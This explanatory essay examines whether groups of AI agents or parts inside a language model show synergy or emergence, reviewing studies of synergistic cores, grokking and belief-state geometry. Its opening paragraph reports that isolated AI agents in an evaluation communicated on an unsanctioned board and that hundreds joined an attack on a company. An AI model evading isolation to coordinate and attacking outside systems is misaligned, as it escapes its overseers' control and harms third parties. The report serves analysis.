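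A much larger group formed in July 2026 without anyone planning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board during an evaluation. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. The messages are good evidence that the agents interacted, even without a measure of synergy. But they don't show whether the group followed rules of its own or had a goal beyond those of its members. Agents with similar tasks might each pursue the same goal individually while sharing tips. It is also unclear whether a collective would include all 1,200 agents, only the 700, or some smaller core.

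### Data for a test of collective agency

To test whether a group like this is an agent, researchers would first need a complete record of every message, with its time and readers, and of each agent's instructions, private reasoning and tool results, because anything that all the agents receive could make them behave alike. They would also need to choose a macro variable in advance, such as the share of agents working on a particular problem. With 1,200 agents, if researchers tested all 719,400 pairs at the 5% level, about 36,000 would pass by chance.

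A record of one event would not be enough, however complete it was. Researchers would have to run the group many times and change one thing at a time:

- To test for interaction, they could deliver messages from a different run. The agents would receive just as many messages of the same kind, but the senders would no longer be responding to them.
- To test for a higher level, they could check whether the full record predicts the macro variable any better than that variable's own past does.
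- To look for a boundary, they could remove agents or add new ones and see whether the rest of the group carries on as before.
- To test for a goal, they could change what the group's actions achieve and tell only a few members. If the whole group changed course, they would still need to know, as with the ants, whether each member had adapted separately.

The guessing game would be an easy place to start. Researchers could freeze three of the ten agents at their current guesses and see whether the other seven compensate. Agents that only follow the feedback would eventually compensate too, so researchers would need to check whether the group recovers faster than a group of such agents.

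Riedl's experiment provides part of what such a test needs. He recorded every guess and assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences between conditions. But the rules and the source of the feedback were the same in all three conditions, so the experiment does not test whether the group has a goal of its own. Riedl and Weidmann compared how well people did with and without an AI, which does not test this either. METR's counts of messages and participants come from a single event.

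## What do the tests show inside a single AI model?

A single language model is also a collection of parts. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some models also have "experts", modules of which only a few process each token. Researchers can record each part's activity exactly and switch any part off.

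### A synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied ΦID to these parts. They studied heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Their procedure for heads was as follows:

1. Give the model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another, and have it write 100 tokens in reply to each.
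2. At every token, record the size of each head's output. The output is a vector, and its size is the vector's length.
3. For every pair of heads, calculate the synergy that persists from one token to the next (Syn→Syn) and the redundancy that persists (Red→Red).
4. Average each head's scores over all its pairs, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

In every model tested, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a "synergistic core". They compare it with the human brain, where earlier research found more synergy in regions that combine information and more redundancy in regions that handle sensation and movement. The core seems to develop through learning, because saved versions of the model Pythia-1B lack the pattern at the start of training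 and show it gradually building up after that.

The ranks show which heads are more synergistic than others, not how much synergy there is. They could be the same even if every pair of heads had ten times as much redundancy as synergy.

A high rank is also weak evidence that heads work together. The paper's methods section defines redundancy by Williams and Beer's rule, while Riedl and Rosas report that the study used Barrett's measure. Both give a positive synergy for two coins that nobody touches. When ΦID uses Barrett's measure, the untouched coins have 2 bits of Syn→Syn and no Red→Red, and negative terms elsewhere keep the total at 2 bits. Heads whose outputs drift slowly and independently would therefore rank as highly synergistic. Shifting each head's recording in time would show how much of the pattern remains without interaction, but the study's only baseline is the untrained network.

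The recordings also leave out the direction of each output, so the analysis treats two outputs of the same size as identical even if they point in different directions and therefore carry different content. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not analyse the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a model's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge.

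### Damaging the core and training it

Two experiments tested whether the synergistic parts matter to what a model does. In the first, the researchers switched off more and more parts and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In all four models tested, starting with the most synergistic parts changed the probabilities more than switching parts off in random order.

The second experiment compared synergistic parts with redundant ones. The researchers added random noise to the weights of selected parts, then tested the model on problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, and least when they added it to the redundant ones.

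These results show that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that synergy makes them important. A head can rank highly because it has little redundancy. Damaging it would then reduce performance even if it never combined its information with another head's, because no other head could replace it. The synergistic heads are also mostly in the middle layers, so comparing them with random heads partly compares different layers. Researchers could test these explanations by damaging random heads from the same layers, or by comparing heads that have equal redundancy but different synergy.

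The researchers also trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half, or a random half, with five runs of each. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy. The advantage, measured as Hedges' g, was about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the three groups did not differ significantly.

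Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the typical variation between runs. A value of 5 is therefore strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may be small. If accuracy varied by 0.2 percentage points from run to run, a g of 5 would mean a gain of one percentage point.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two kinds of training by citing earlier findings that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation, which could happen anywhere in a network. That may be right, but the two kinds of training also used different sets of problems, so the data could explain the contrast instead.

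The measure describes how the sizes of heads' outputs predict one another, regardless of what the outputs achieve, so these results don't show whether the model, or something inside it, has goals. A model rewarded for giving wrong answers to mathematics problems would still have to work out the right answers to avoid them reliably, so it could well have the same synergistic core as a model rewarded for right answers. To look for a goal, researchers would need a test like that of Kenton and colleagues, which changes what the answers achieve.

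### When to call behaviour emergent

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers should call a system's behaviour "emergent" only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. The core is one of their three main examples.

AI researchers usually use "emergent abilities" to mean skills that large models have and smaller ones lack, which is different from the emergence tested here. Critics have pointed out that a skill can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right. As models grow, the chance of getting each digit right might rise steadily from 60% to 75% to 90%. The chance of getting all ten right would then rise from 0.6% to 5.6% to 35%, which looks like a sudden new skill. Synergy doesn't depend on comparing models of different sizes, so this problem doesn't affect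 the thesis.

But having some synergy is a very weak requirement, since even a single logic gate meets it. In an appendix, Riedl and Rosas work through the AND gate, where the target is 1 only if both sources are 1. They measure synergy as the most information a variable can give about the target while giving none about either source alone. The best such variable is whether the sources match. If they differ, the target must be 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This gives 0.311 bits of synergy, compared with 0.5 under Williams and Beer's rule. The thesis can rule out claims of emergence where there is no synergy, but it doesn't pick out the cases that people find remarkable.

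Riedl and Rosas address this partly by grading the evidence in five steps: detecting synergy, locating it, showing that it has effects, controlling it, and using it to predict something new. They credit the study of the synergistic core with the first four, which is generous. Ranks alone do not establish that there is any synergy to detect. The damage experiments show that certain heads have effects, but not that their synergy does. For control, the study's researchers trained the synergistic heads and measured accuracy, but did not report whether the training changed the heads' synergy.

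They also respond to the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They argue that simpler measures mix synergy with redundancy, and that PID can serve as a vocabulary for interpreting those measures even when nobody calculates it. The second point weakens their thesis, because reasoning in PID's terms without calculating anything can go wrong, as it does in their own argument about human-AI pairs. Another objection is that other methods, such as causal abstraction, already identify higher-level variables in networks. They reply that those methods find the variables but do not classify the information as redundant, unique or synergistic, which fairly describes what PID adds.

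The most basic objection is that attention heads, teams of agents and human-AI pairs share nothing but the word "synergy". Riedl and Rosas treat this as an empirical question and offer five conjectures that later research could test.

### Sudden generalisation

The first conjecture concerns "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after a long plateau, suddenly becomes good at examples it has not seen. Riedl and Rosas suggest that redundancy dominates inside the network during memorisation and abruptly gives way to synergy when the network generalises. They propose tracking the O-information, which is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when synergy outweighs redundancy. If the O-information changes sign during the jump in test accuracy, and a penalty on synergy delays the jump, that would support the conjecture. If it instead changes smoothly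 with accuracy on the training examples, the conjecture is wrong.

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) offers partial support, documenting a shift between synergy and redundancy during grokking.

There is also evidence that the network changes gradually inside. The standard example is modular addition, or arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that Nanda and colleagues found that networks solve this task with trigonometric identities, and that the circuit that does this grows while test accuracy is still on a plateau. Test accuracy jumps only when the circuit is complete, and the network then removes the parts that stored memorised answers. If synergy grows along with the circuit, the O-information would change before the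 jump, when accuracy on the training examples was already high and steady. The proposed criteria do not cover this outcome.

In modular addition, the task itself cannot explain a shift from redundancy to synergy. If both numbers are random, neither one alone gives any information about the answer, so all the information is synergistic, as with XOR. This is true whether the network has memorised the answer to 9 + 5 or can calculate it. Any shift would therefore have to be in how the network arranges the information internally.

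### Four untested conjectures

Riedl and Rosas cite findings that fit the other four conjectures, but no direct tests of them.

| Conjecture | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail at some easy-looking tasks because the tasks require a lot of synergy | Accuracy falls as the task's synergy rises, even among tasks that people find equally hard | Accuracy is unrelated to synergy, or difficulty for people explains the failures |
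| Writing out its reasoning lets a model spread synergy over many tokens | Reasoning models have less synergy at each token than standard models, and extra reasoning helps less on tasks with more synergy | Reasoning models have as much synergy at each token, or more |
| Models do worse when instructions arrive over several messages because this disrupts synergy | The drop in accuracy grows with the task's synergy and disappears for mostly redundant tasks | The drop is unrelated to synergy |
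| Reasoning about other minds draws on the synergistic core | Prompts that require it raise synergy in the core but not elsewhere | Synergy in the core does not change |

The first three depend on measuring how much synergy a task requires, which is hard. One of their examples is a question that some models get wrong: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? A single question with a fixed answer carries no information to decompose, so we need a family of similar questions. In one such family, the place may be near or far, and the errand may or may not need the car, with all four combinations equally common. You should walk only if the place is near *and* the errand doesn't need the car. This is the AND case again, but so is the question of whether a shop is both open and nearby. The amount of synergy therefore doesn't explain why the car wash question is harder. It may be harder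 because the model has to notice that the errand matters.

### Belief states in small networks

Researchers have also looked inside networks for the structures that ε-machines describe. They usually begin with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. One such process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats.

Someone who knows these rules still has to work out where in the cycle the process is. At first, all three positions are equally likely. If the first token is a 1, it is either the regular 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the regular 1 is twice as likely. The observer should give a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the regular 0. If the second token is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so the next token is certainly a 0. A set of probabilities over the hidden states is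 called a belief state. The belief states that an observer keeps returning to correspond to the causal states of the process's ε-machine, which in this example are the three positions in the cycle.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict tokens from processes of this kind. They then used linear regression to try to read the correct belief state from the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. This worked even for a process whose belief states form a fractal. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so the regression was not imposing the shape on the data.

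A second process emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). Although the network was trained to predict only the next token, it had learned to represent information about later tokens too.

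These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updates its belief states. They note that the full set of probabilities for natural language would not fit in the network's activations without compression.

### Belief states in larger models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. For each combination of model and process, the best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then altered the activations for the last ten letters to represent a different belief state, and the model's predictions shifted to match it. Inserting random belief states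 had no such effect. However, the researchers had selected processes that models predict well. A belief state also includes the next-token probabilities, which could account for much of the effect on predictions.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026) added one in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. He had a language model write ordinary text while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the current one occasionally changed to a neighbour. A network with 110 million parameters, trained on this text, represented the belief state with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached an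 R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first network's score therefore came from recognising each direction, and only a little from knowing how the directions follow one another.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for similar structures without planting any. He found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, the features' combined position predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of three random groups. Only one of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, also had a convincing effect when he used it to steer the model. He calls the evidence preliminary.

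A belief state in this sense is a set of probabilities about the source of some text, and a model can have one without wanting anything.

These studies also look for the ε-machine of the *data* inside the network, which is different from finding a closed level of the network itself. To test closure as Rosas defines it, researchers could treat the belief state they read from the activations as the macro variable and all the activations as the micro level, then check whether the activations predict later belief states better than the current belief state alone does. Since each new token comes from outside, the test would have to take the tokens as given, as an ε-transducer does. For large models, it may help to work on one module at a time. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) proves that if each module's predictive model is the smallest possible, so is the combined model.

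None of the belief-state studies includes this test, but Balcells and colleagues came close. In some trials, they replaced a layer's activations for the last ten letters with ones calculated from a belief state, discarding everything else the model had computed there. When they did this in the later layers, the model's predictions were often about as accurate as those of the unmodified model. This suggests that the discarded detail added little to the prediction of the next letter. It is not yet evidence of closure, because the model could still use its activations for the thousands of earlier letters, and the researchers measured only the next prediction, not the belief states that followed.
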